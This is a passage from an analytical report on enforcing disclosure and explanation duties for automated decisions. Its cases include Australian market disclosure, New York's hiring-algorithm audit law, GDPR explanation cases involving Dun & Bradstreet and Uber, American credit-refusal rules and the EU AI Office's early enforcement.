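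Better trading technology may also have reduced spreads, so Choi compared Australia with New Zealand. Suppose the average Australian spread fell from 2.0% to 1.5% of the share price, while the New Zealand spread fell from 2.4% to 2.2% (these numbers are invented). Choi would then attribute 0.2 points of the Australian fall to a general trend and the remaining 0.3 to the enforcement strategy.

New Zealand is a reasonable but imperfect benchmark. Huang, Marsden and Poskitt explain in *The impact of disclosure reform on the NZX's financial information environment* that New Zealand gave its own continuous disclosure rule legal force in December 2002. If that reform also made New Zealand shares easier to trade, a comparison that spans the date would understate the Australian improvement. Analysts' forecasts in New Zealand moved closer together after the reform but did not become more accurate.

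Australia's own earlier reform had even less effect on forecasts. Brown, Taylor and Walter's *The impact of statutory sanctions on the level and information content of voluntary corporate disclosure* (1999) found that analysts' forecasts became neither more accurate nor less varied after Australia introduced civil and criminal sanctions. Any increase in voluntary disclosure was confined to smaller companies and those that had performed relatively poorly. The study covers only a short period after the change.

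Taken with Choi's results, this suggests that severe sanctions available in law have little effect until the regulator also has milder ones it is willing to use. Ayres and Braithwaite would expect this, given their example of an agency whose only sanction is to take a television station off the air. But the studies used different methods and periods, so the contrast is suggestive at best. Choi's evidence on forecasts is also weaker than the evidence on trading, because only the trading results use New Zealand as a comparison to account for other changes.

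### Watching a competitor get caught

If a regulator can punish only a handful of companies, most of the benefit has to come from the effect on other companies. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *The effectiveness of sanctions on disclosure regulation*, tested for this effect in companies in the same industry as one that ASIC had punished. After civil or administrative sanctions, shares in these companies became significantly easier to trade than shares in other industries. Chen and colleagues conclude that lighter, cheaper sanctions are useful.

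The likely explanation is that managers saw a competitor get into trouble and started disclosing more information, or disclosing it sooner. Another possibility is that investors trusted the whole industry more after seeing ASIC act, even if its companies changed nothing. Desai and Ramsay also noticed that infringement notices clustered by industry, with three of the four in 2006 going to healthcare companies. ASIC may have been watching an entire industry at the time, in which case closer monitoring could have caused some of the improvement.

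The result is still one of the more hopeful ones for AI. If a privacy authority fined one bank for a misleading credit explanation and published enough detail to show what was wrong with it, other banks might improve their own explanation letters, even if the authority never inspected them. If the fine were for sending no letter, other banks would learn only that they have to send one.

Enforcement that improves disclosure can also cost shareholders more than it benefits them. Christensen, Liu and Maffett reached this conclusion, according to Chicago Booth's *Increased Enforcement Can Drive Down Stock Values*, after studying the Financial Reporting Review Panel, a British body that checked company accounts and focused on particular sectors. Companies in those sectors appear to have improved their disclosure, but their share prices fell and they paid about $32,000 more in audit fees than companies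 outside the programme. The average audit fee in the sample was $784,000.

Shareholders both pay for and use better financial accounts, so the share price reflects both the cost and the benefit. A bank's shareholders would pay for better refusal letters, but rejected applicants would get most of the benefit. A fall in the bank's share price after stricter enforcement would therefore be very weak evidence of whether the letters were worth improving.

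### Why investors are better placed than applicants

The Australian evidence from forecasts and trading is indirect, because both can improve for reasons unrelated to what companies announce. But it does test, to some extent, whether the announcements are informative. An analyst who relies on a misleading announcement will publish a poor forecast, and the error becomes public when the company reports its earnings. Investors who believe the announcement lose money, so they have reason to check it against other sources. Small shareholders benefit from this scrutiny even if they never read an announcement, because the experts' judgement affects the share price.

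Nobody is paid to read a loan rejection letter critically on the applicant's behalf, and the applicant doesn't find out later what really drove the decision. If the bank cites high debts and refuses again after the applicant has paid them off, the applicant may suspect that debt wasn't the real reason. But the bank could have changed its model in the meantime, or the applicant's income could have fallen.

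An authority could create a rough substitute for analysts' forecasts. It might show people a sample of refusal letters, ask them to predict what the bank would decide if, for example, the applicant's debts were halved, and then run the altered application through the model to check. Their predictions would be little better than guesses if the letter was uninformative, and confident but wrong if it was false. Unlike forecasts and share prices, this test requires access to the model and someone willing to pay for it.

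### Vitamins on the label

Food labels have a much larger audience than company announcements, but shoppers are in roughly the same position as the loan applicant, because they cannot taste how much vitamin C a product contains. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses American nutrition labels as a warning because advocates of AI transparency often cite them as a model.

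The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed standard nutrition labels in 1973. In 1994, it tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Some of the errors may have been unintentional, since both vitamins break down in storage. But a shopper comparing two labels could easily have chosen the wrong product, even though both labels followed the required format.

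The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for food labels, later stopped random sampling. From 1998 to 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels, in a market with hundreds of thousands of claims. Shen and colleagues conclude that the government had in effect handed food labelling over to private companies.

Two injunctions in about ten years could, in principle, mean that the enforcement pyramid was working and most companies corrected their labels after an informal warning. ASIC's 14 paid notices in seven years are also few, but researchers in Australia could use market data to check whether disclosure was improving. The American agencies lost their best means of telling widespread compliance from widespread error when they stopped sampling, so they could no longer know when to escalate. They escalated too rarely for the labels to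 be a good test of whether escalation works.

Private enforcement filled only part of the gap. Consumers cannot sue over misleading labels under federal law, although some groups have sued under state laws. Competitors can sue, and the juice maker POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola, alleging that it exaggerated the pomegranate content of one of its drinks. Another federal agency was investigating POM's own health claims at the time. Competitors have the money and expertise to test a rival's product. A bank might likewise spot an implausible explanation from another bank, but it would have little reason to complain if its own letters were no better.

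AI training data is harder to check than a claim about vitamin C, which a laboratory can test. A model may have learned from a book without reproducing its text, and questioning the model won't reveal whether people consented to the use of their data. Shen and colleagues think regulators may need access to the training data, or complaints from data workers and suppliers who know that a summary is wrong. Developers also have a reason to stay vague that food companies mostly lack. Admitting to the use of copyrighted books gives the publishers evidence for a lawsuit, which could cost the developer far more than the penalty for an incomplete summary.

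## Field audits of New York City's hiring-algorithm law

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that makes employers publish statistics on how their hiring software treats different groups. Two research teams searched for these documents and checked the ones they found, much as the FDA once sampled food labels. State auditors later examined how well the city itself was checking the documents.

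### What employers must do

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers "automated employment decision tools", such as software that scores CVs or recommends whom to interview. An employer may use such a tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion only if:

- an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year
- the employer's website shows a summary of the results and the date the employer began using the tool
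- the employer tells candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.

The notice is the closest the law comes to requiring an explanation, but it doesn't include the reasons a candidate was rejected. It must include instructions for requesting a different selection process, although the employer doesn't have to offer one.

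The main figure in a bias audit is the *impact ratio*, the share of a group that the tool selects divided by the same share for the group selected at the highest rate. In an example from the city's rules, a tool selects 52% of white applicants and 44% of Black applicants, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. American employment regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the *four-fifths rule*, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law requires no action after a bad result, though employers must still obey other laws against discrimination.

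The same department enforces the law, with penalties of up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones. Each day an employer uses a tool unlawfully is a separate violation, and so is each failure to notify a candidate. The city's lawyers can also ask a court to order compliance. The agency therefore has a short enforcement pyramid, with penalties that rise for repeat violations.

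### Who decides whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, an employer might rank candidates by combining a software score, a written test and a recruiter's opinion. The employer needs an audit if the score counts for 40% and the others for 30% each, but not if all three count equally, even though the same software's score may still cause a candidate to be rejected.

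Employers make this judgement themselves, and the city keeps no central collection of audits that would show who has made it. The vendor, which usually knows most about the software, has no duties under the law.

### What 155 students found

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained 155 Cornell University students to look for employers' audit reports and notices as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, the students checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13.

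Only 267 of the employers had openings in the city at the time, and 14 of those (5%) had posted an audit report. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates. It also included employers from an earlier search for published audits, which probably made the share higher than among employers in general.

An outsider cannot tell whether an employer that published nothing broke the law or fell outside it, so the low numbers do not prove that most employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation *null compliance*. They list seven possible explanations for an unsuccessful search, and the right-hand column below applies the wording of the law to each.

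| Possible explanation | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
| It uses a tool but doesn't know about the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor or waiting for the results | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but has decided not to publish it | Yes, if it is using the tool |
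| It sends the notice by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It has put the documents somewhere hard to find | Probably, because the rules require a "clear and conspicuous" place |

The researchers also contacted employers through the consumer organisation Consumer Reports. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some were surely right, but nobody outside these companies could check. Another employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York in order to comply, a real change that produced no disclosure. If the city raised its fines, more employers might do the same, or give the software's score less weight until the law no longer applied.

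Publishing an audit is also risky, because an applicant or a federal regulator could use a low impact ratio as evidence of discrimination. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for ignoring the law at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. Missed notices could push it higher. A discrimination case can cost much more, so a lawyer might reasonably advise a client with bad results to keep them private.

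Some employers may have followed such advice. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. In a companion study by Groves and colleagues, however, auditors said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market score below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

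Even published documents were difficult to find. Students often ran out of time after clicking through an average of 17 to 19 pages, and some documents were in website footers or among privacy notices and diversity statements. One employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool. None of the reports explained enough to help a job seeker decide whether to apply.

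### What the published numbers can tell a reader

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, because one report can cover several tools or jobs. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, so employers do publish some unflattering results.

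A low ratio can also be due to chance when a group is small. In the city's own example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The rules let auditors leave out the ratio for groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which avoids such flukes but often removes Indigenous applicants from the comparison.

A more common problem is that employers don't know every applicant's race or sex. This information was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits, and for most applicants in several. City guidance forbids auditors from guessing it.

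Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference the missing applicants could make. If a tool selected *s* of the *n* applicants known to belong to a group, and *x* applicants are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from

*s*/(*n* + *x*) to (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*).

The lowest possible selection rate for a group assumes that all the applicants of unknown sex or race belong to it and that the tool rejected them. The highest assumes that the tool selected them all. In the city's example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, and 250 applicants were of unknown sex or race, so the selection rate for Black applicants could be as low as 27% or as high as 66%. The impact ratio, which compares that rate with the rate for white applicants, could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27, instead of the reported 0.84.

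Under this method, 70% of the published ratios could actually be below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they are spread across groups in the same proportions as the other applicants, the figure falls to 28%, which is still high enough that a reader can't assume a reassuring ratio is accurate.

Some audits may not describe the employer's own hiring. The rules allow employers that use the same tool to pool their data, and readers often can't tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the audit. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seem to contain some of the same results for tools made by the vendor HireVue. An auditor who lacks enough real data may use test data instead, as 16% of the reports did. In at least one case, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the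 audit could not show whether the tool was biased.

A few of the faults were clear breaches that an inspector could spot without statistics. For example, 86% of the audits omitted the date the employer began using the tool, which the law requires. But Gerchick and colleagues attribute only a small part of the problems they found to breaches. Audits that followed the rules could still be incomplete or inaccurate. Heavier fines might well get employers to add the missing dates, but an employer could still pay for a lawful audit every year and tell applicants almost nothing about its own hiring.

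Companies made strong claims despite these weaknesses. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor gave tools a "pass" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

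### How the city checked

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the agency's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits.

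Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. Both write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and so benefits if employers worry about enforcement. DCI also carried out the audits in which Gerchick and colleagues found repeated results.

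The Comptroller did not establish that all 17 were breaches. If they were, and the agency's one finding was among them, the agency caught about 6% of the breaches in documents it was already reviewing. In the earlier example of empty explanations, fines had to be very large to work at a detection rate that low. The agency had an unusually easy task, since researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had already found the 32 companies. Its review did not cover the much larger number of employers that had published nothing.

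According to DLA Piper, the agency did not use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office, which could have supplied expertise. The failure was therefore partly due to inadequate effort and procedure, and better-prepared inspectors would probably have caught more.

The agency relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 telephone line, 75% of their calls went to the wrong place. Timko and Schmidt report that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Under the official guidance, complainants should also give the tool's name and type, which a candidate who never received a notice is unlikely to know.

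In its reply, the agency argued that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked the resources to go beyond a mainly complaint-driven approach. But employers decide for themselves whether the law applies, so evidence would be scarce even if non-compliance were widespread. Only someone with the power to ask employers how they use their software can find out whether they comply. Wright and colleagues believed the law gave the agency no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller concluded that the agency could act proactively and rarely did.

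The agency accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. A demonstration could settle whether the law covers a tool, and the agency would learn more from it than from a published summary. But the agency declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

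Timko and Schmidt describe enforcement actions during this period as rare and without follow-up. The case shows how an enforcer can stay at the lowest level of enforcement because it doesn't recognise breaches, even when the documents are public and the main figures are simple ratios. Employers' poor record isn't evidence that escalation fails, because they had little reason to expect that a warning would lead to a fine.

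The law also reveals more about the organisations that use AI than about those that develop it. It puts pressure on vendors only through their customers. This may have some effect, since Wright and colleagues found five audit reports that vendors had published though they had no duty to. The vendors may have wanted to reassure employers or to advertise.

### A tougher agency in 2026

The agency gained a new commissioner and more resources in 2026. The commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November note from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. It lists algorithmic decision-making, pricing and subscriptions among Levine's early priorities, and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI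 threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that the city's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws.

The effect of this on Local Law 144 is less clear. The agency's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, has a complaint form and links to the rules but lists no fines. The adopted rule took effect in July 2023, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* on the city's rules website. The city has also ordered a study of how these tools affect employees, through *Local Law 25 of 2026*, but a study does not change what employers must publish.

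If the agency starts fining employers, researchers will be able to compare new audits with those Gerchick and colleagues collected before the fines. Besides counting reports, they could check whether employers replace pooled data with their own, collect demographic information from more applicants, and keep publishing when the results are bad.

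## Court and regulator cases on explaining automated decisions to individuals

New York's law requires employers to tell job candidates that software will assess them, but not why it rejected them. The GDPR lets people in Europe demand that reason, and American credit law requires lenders to give one. Some people who received an uninformative answer have gone to an authority or a court. Their cases can show whether a single explanation improved over several rounds of legal pressure.

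### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, whom the courts call CK, after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) automatically rated her as not creditworthy. Her case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, which ruled on it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

D&B sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to provide meaningful information about the logic behind the score. D&B appealed, arguing that trade secrets excused it from saying more. In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against D&B because CK still couldn't tell how the company had arrived at her score.

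That ruling became final, which put more pressure on D&B, but when CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce it, the city refused. It considered D&B's answer sufficient, although D&B had told CK nothing new since the court rejected that answer.

CK appealed again. Vienna's administrative court saw clear signs that the information was false as well as sparse. The score D&B had sent CK suggested very good credit, while its assessment for the phone company indicated the opposite. The contradiction was unusually easy to spot because someone with excellent credit should not fail a check for a €10 contract.

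The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what D&B should provide. The expert's list included the personal data D&B had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given CK on each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. D&B would also have to list the scores it had calculated with the same formula in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information. For example, if the disclosed formula gave somebody 60 points but D&B had recorded 40, D&B had not disclosed the formula it actually used. The Vienna court then asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required.

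### What makes an explanation meaningful

In February 2025, the CJEU ruled that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision is made and of its result. The court reasoned that people can't properly exercise their right to contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The firm must therefore explain, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data.

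| What a firm might provide | Is it enough? |
|---|---|
| The formula or algorithm alone | No, because it is not concise and intelligible |
| A detailed description of every step | No, for the same reason |
| A statement that the system is too complex to explain | No, because complexity does not remove the duty |
| An account of a procedure the firm did not use | No, because the explanation must cover what the firm actually did |
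| How far different personal data would have changed the result | Possibly, if the national court finds it clear enough |

The cases in the first two rows block an obvious form of formal compliance. A firm under pressure to disclose more could send a customer 40 pages of code, which would look open without helping the customer understand the decision. Under the CJEU's test, the extra length counts against the firm.

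However, an expert checking D&B's account needs the formula, even though it is useless to CK. The CJEU partly resolved this by requiring a firm that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data to give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. A country can't decide this in advance, so the CJEU ruled out Austria's general rule that trade secrets override access. The person can receive a short explanation while the authority or court examines the full version. But the ruling doesn't require authorities or courts to check explanations routinely, and many of them would need an expert like the one in Vienna to do so.

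The last row of the table is the most practical. The expert mentioned date of birth, address and sex among the data that D&B might have used. Suppose D&B had written that CK would have passed at a different address. She would be unlikely to move for a phone contract, but she could argue that her address is weak evidence of whether she pays her bills. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* draws a similar standard from earlier work by Edwards and Veale, that even an accurate list of influences isn't meaningful if the person can't use it to contest, correct or object. The letter about her address meets this standard, while one that cites "socio-demographic factors" doesn't, even if it is true.

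A firm can still choose which change to mention. If CK would also have passed had she been ten years older, D&B could mention her age and leave out the address. Either explanation would be true, but one might embarrass D&B much more than the other.

The ruling also matters for banks that depend on a vendor's secret scoring model. The phone company made the contract decision, but the duty to explain the score fell on D&B, which had calculated it and knew how it was produced. If a vendor only supplies software that a bank runs itself, the duty would usually fall on the bank, which would have to get the information from the vendor.

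Metikoš and Ausloos (2025) argue in *The Right to an Explanation in Practice* that the AI Act's right to an explanation (Article 86) leaves many legal questions open, and that existing GDPR cases can help answer them. A European bank could therefore use the CJEU's test to prepare for Article 86.

### Austria after the ruling

The Austrian authority (DSB) began with persuasion. Twelve days after the judgment, it sent the trade association for credit agencies a letter explaining the ruling, *Mitteilung der Datenschutzbehörde* (2025). Such a letter takes little effort and reaches every agency at once, including those that no customer has ever challenged.

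A duty to explain won't help much if a credit agency believes that the duty doesn't apply to it. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* describes an agency that denied making automated decisions. An Austrian court ruled that calculating a score automatically counts as a decision if other companies rely heavily on the score, and that the agency had broken its duty to explain. The court tested the agency's claim that the law didn't apply, which no outsider did in most of the New York cases.

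### Uber, Ola and €4,000 a day

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola went to court in Amsterdam. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* (2023), Uber told some drivers it had deactivated their accounts for fraud. The drivers, who could no longer earn money through the app, wanted to know what Uber thought they had done.

In the first round, the court ordered Ola to explain an automated decision but rejected the Uber drivers' request for an explanation. EU Law Analysis (2021) called the Ola ruling the first to require an organisation to explain the logic of a fully automated decision under the GDPR. The court accepted that Uber's decisions were not fully automated, so the duty to explain them did not apply.

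The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed this in April 2023. It found that Uber's human review was little more than symbolic, and ordered Uber to disclose the factors behind the deactivations and, in general terms, their relative weight. The court did not let Uber use trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining the decisions (Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, 2023). Two other rulings that day covered how Uber matches drivers to passengers, sets fares and calculates ratings, as well as Ola's fraud scores and earnings profiles. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), notes that the drivers won most of what they asked for.

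Uber responded to the order with more information but not a better explanation. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the drivers' union, reports that Uber told two of the drivers more about its human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed, and nothing about the automated part. Uber also argued again that the decisions had not been automated. In October 2023, a judge in Amsterdam found that Uber had failed to comply and owed €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day. A news report, *Uber still dragging its feet on algorithmic transparency, Dutch court finds* (2023), gives the same figures.

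At €4,000 a day, the total covers 146 days of non-compliance. The judge refused to cap the penalties, believing they could give Uber enough incentive to comply. He or she also suggested that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to avoid revealing its business model. If so, the incentive was weak, because the penalties would come to only about €1.5 million a year, while Uber's worldwide revenue in 2023 was about $37 billion. Keeping its fraud detection secret could easily have been worth more to Uber than avoiding the penalties.

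Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* reports that the judge accepted the explanation Uber gave a third driver under the same order. It is unclear whether the other two drivers ever received an acceptable explanation.

Two months later, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €10 million for giving drivers incomplete information (AP, 2023). The fine was 17 times the court penalties, though it concerned information for drivers in general rather than two individuals. Among other faults, Uber's privacy statement did not explicitly mention the right to transfer one's data to another company, and it said too little about where Uber sent drivers' data. Officials could find both faults by reading the privacy statement, without examining Uber's software.

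In May 2025, the Dutch contact point for the OECD's guidelines on responsible business concluded that Uber's practices for deactivating drivers still fell short on transparency and on ways for drivers to complain. The contact point can publish its findings and make recommendations, but it can't fine anyone.

### Two German fines

Data protection authorities in Germany have fined financial companies for inadequate explanations of automated refusals. In May 2023, the Berlin authority announced a €300,000 fine against a bank that had automatically rejected a customer's credit card application. The customer, who had a good credit rating and a regular high income, asked why. The bank replied with general remarks about its scoring procedure and refused to say why it considered this customer a poor risk. The authority treated that reply as a breach, so answering the customer was not enough to comply.

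The Hamburg authority announced a similar fine of €492,000 in September 2025. A financial company had rejected credit card applications from several customers with good credit, then failed to explain the decisions adequately when the customers asked.

The Berlin bank reacted differently from Uber. It admitted the breach, changed its procedures and promised further improvements, and the authority reduced the fine in return. This is close to what Ayres and Braithwaite had in mind, since the authority responded to the bank's cooperation as well as its offence. But nobody has published the bank's later letters, so outsiders can't tell whether its customers now receive reasons they can use.

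The size of the penalty doesn't explain the difference, since Uber already owed nearly twice as much as the Berlin bank. One likely reason is that the bank accepted that the duty applied to it, while Uber was still contesting this after losing on appeal. The bank may also have had less reason for secrecy. Telling customers which part of their application counted against them reveals little, but Uber could argue that explaining its fraud checks would help dishonest drivers avoid them.

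### American lenders and the missing regulator

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) confirmed in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022) that American credit law requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, however they make the decision. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, a lender must give the precise reasons even if its model is too complex for the lender to identify them. Cooley's *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022) concludes that a lender may therefore break the law simply by using such a model.

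A second circular, in September 2023, dealt with false reasons. Regulation B includes a sample form that lists common grounds for refusal. The CFPB warned that a lender may not tick the closest ground on the list if it isn't the real one. A bank may not, for example, cite high debt when it refused an applicant because of their postcode. A reason can also be too vague, as "purchasing history" probably would be if a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of the shops they use.

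In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other documents, in a notice published in the Federal Register (2025). It gave only general reasons for the whole batch. It wanted guidance to reduce the burden on companies, it was cutting back its own enforcement, and it did not think anyone's reliance on the guidance justified keeping it. The CFPB called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but said it would not prioritise action in the meantime against companies that departed from the guidance.

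The notice left the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B unchanged, so lenders still have to give specific and accurate reasons. NCLC (2025), a consumer law organisation, explains how lawyers can use the withdrawn documents in lawsuits. The circulars' reasoning may still persuade a judge.

The CFPB moved down the enforcement pyramid for every lender at once, whether or not they had improved. Lenders that took the 2022 and 2023 warnings seriously may conclude that they could have waited. Researchers could compare refusal letters from before and after the May 2025 withdrawal. If the letters became vaguer, that would suggest the threat of enforcement had been improving them. The comparison would be imperfect because state authorities and other federal agencies can still act against lenders.

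### Who ends up in court

CK spent years fighting over a phone contract worth €10 a month, when most people would have tried another company. The Uber and Ola drivers had the support of a union and a campaign group, Worker Info Exchange. Firms that send a good explanation at the first request, or after a phone call from the authority, rarely appear in court records, so these cases probably make gentle enforcement look less effective than it is. But the records also leave out people who don't sue because they believe a false explanation.

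Court cases also tend to leave out the most important evidence, which is the explanation the person finally receives. A judgment describes the explanation the court rejected, but its replacement usually arrives in a private letter. More than five years after the original ruling against D&B, the CJEU told the Vienna court how to interpret the law but left it to decide what the company had to do next. It is unclear what CK eventually received.

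In a newer collective action for Uber drivers in seven European countries, the foundation WIE International is seeking much more than an explanation. It wants the court to stop Uber from setting pay and allocating rides automatically. In a summary of its claim, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the foundation alleges that drivers still don't know which data Uber uses or how that data affects their income.

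The foundation used access requests to collect data on drivers' completed rides, and commissioned the economic consultancy Oxera to analyse it. Oxera's preliminary estimate is that 48% of the drivers in the Dutch data now earn less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. These figures come from one side in a lawsuit, and Uber can dispute them. They also don't explain why any particular driver got a particular fare. But they give drivers evidence of the system's effects that doesn't depend on Uber's account of how it works.

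## The enforcement record against AI developers

CK and the Uber drivers had to go to court themselves, but the AI Office can act against developers of general-purpose AI models without waiting for a complaint. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office gained the power to investigate and fine them on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal questions three weeks later, and in early December it was still assessing the answers from OpenAI and Anthropic.

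### From a voluntary code to a recall

The Office's tools closely resemble the enforcement pyramid. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes its main powers as designed to escalate in sequence. The table adds the voluntary steps below these powers and puts withdrawal above fines, the same position Ayres and Braithwaite give to the loss of a licence.

| Step | Legal basis | What happens |
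|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | Voluntary | A developer signs up to a standard way of meeting its duties |
| Informal contact | None needed | The Office talks to developers, who may hand over documents |
| Request for information | Article 91 | The developer must supply documents and answers |
| Evaluation | Article 92 | The Office or outside experts test the model, and can demand access to its source code |
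| Corrective measures | Article 93 | The developer must meet a duty or reduce a risk |
| Fine | Article 101 | The developer pays up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Article 93 | The model becomes partly or wholly unavailable in the EU |

The Office doesn't have to take every step in order. It can fine a developer for breaching a duty without first testing the model, and it can also fine one for giving incomplete or misleading answers to a request. Christoph puts the limit for such answers at 1% of turnover, but that figure comes from Article 99, which covers answers to national authorities. Article 101 has a single limit of 3%. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, lists misleading answers and refusal of access to a model among the grounds for a fine under Article 101. On paper, a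 developer that sends the Office a misleading file risks the same maximum fine as one that sends nothing.

A developer can also stop the escalation by offering commitments in a "structured dialogue", which the Office may hold before ordering corrective measures. The Commission then makes those commitments binding. This option covers systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models, so it wouldn't apply to a dispute over a vague training-data summary.

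The lowest step of enforcement rewards developers for signing the code of practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, while Meta was the most prominent developer that had not when Christoph wrote in May 2026. The Commission has promised to trust signatories more and to send other developers more requests, which they must answer in more detail. A developer can therefore gain the Commission's trust by promising to follow the code, whereas a watched firm in Harrington's model has to pass an inspection to regain trust.

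### A year of persuasion

Developers' duties began in August 2025, a year before the Office could enforce them, so for that year the EU in effect relied on persuasion, with enforcement due on a known date. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* calls the Office's approach in that period very cooperative. Mätzler's firm represents developers in their dealings with the Office.

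Persuasion had mixed results. In March, an official said that some smaller developers had been forthcoming but larger ones hesitated to share information, including the mandatory summary of training data (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). By late August, many developers had published only sketchy summaries or none at all, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

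Ayres and Braithwaite would expect persuasion to fail without a credible threat. But these developers knew that the AI Office would be able to fine them from August 2026, and the larger ones still hadn't published summaries. Some may have had a lawful reason to wait, since models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This is another case of null compliance, because an outsider can't always tell whether a missing summary is late or not yet due. The AI Office started asking developers about compliance, whereas the New York agency waited for complaints.

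### Who received the first requests

Reports give different dates for the first requests. Mätzler dates them to 24 August. This fits Euractiv's interview of 26 August, in which the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed the requests at a press briefing on 1 September, so that is the date of the announcement.

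The number of recipients is also slightly uncertain. Virkkunen told Euractiv that more than 30 companies had received questions about copyright, and that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about security. Later reports use "more than 30" for all the requests. Both counts can be right if the security questions went to only a few companies, or to companies that also received the copyright questions.

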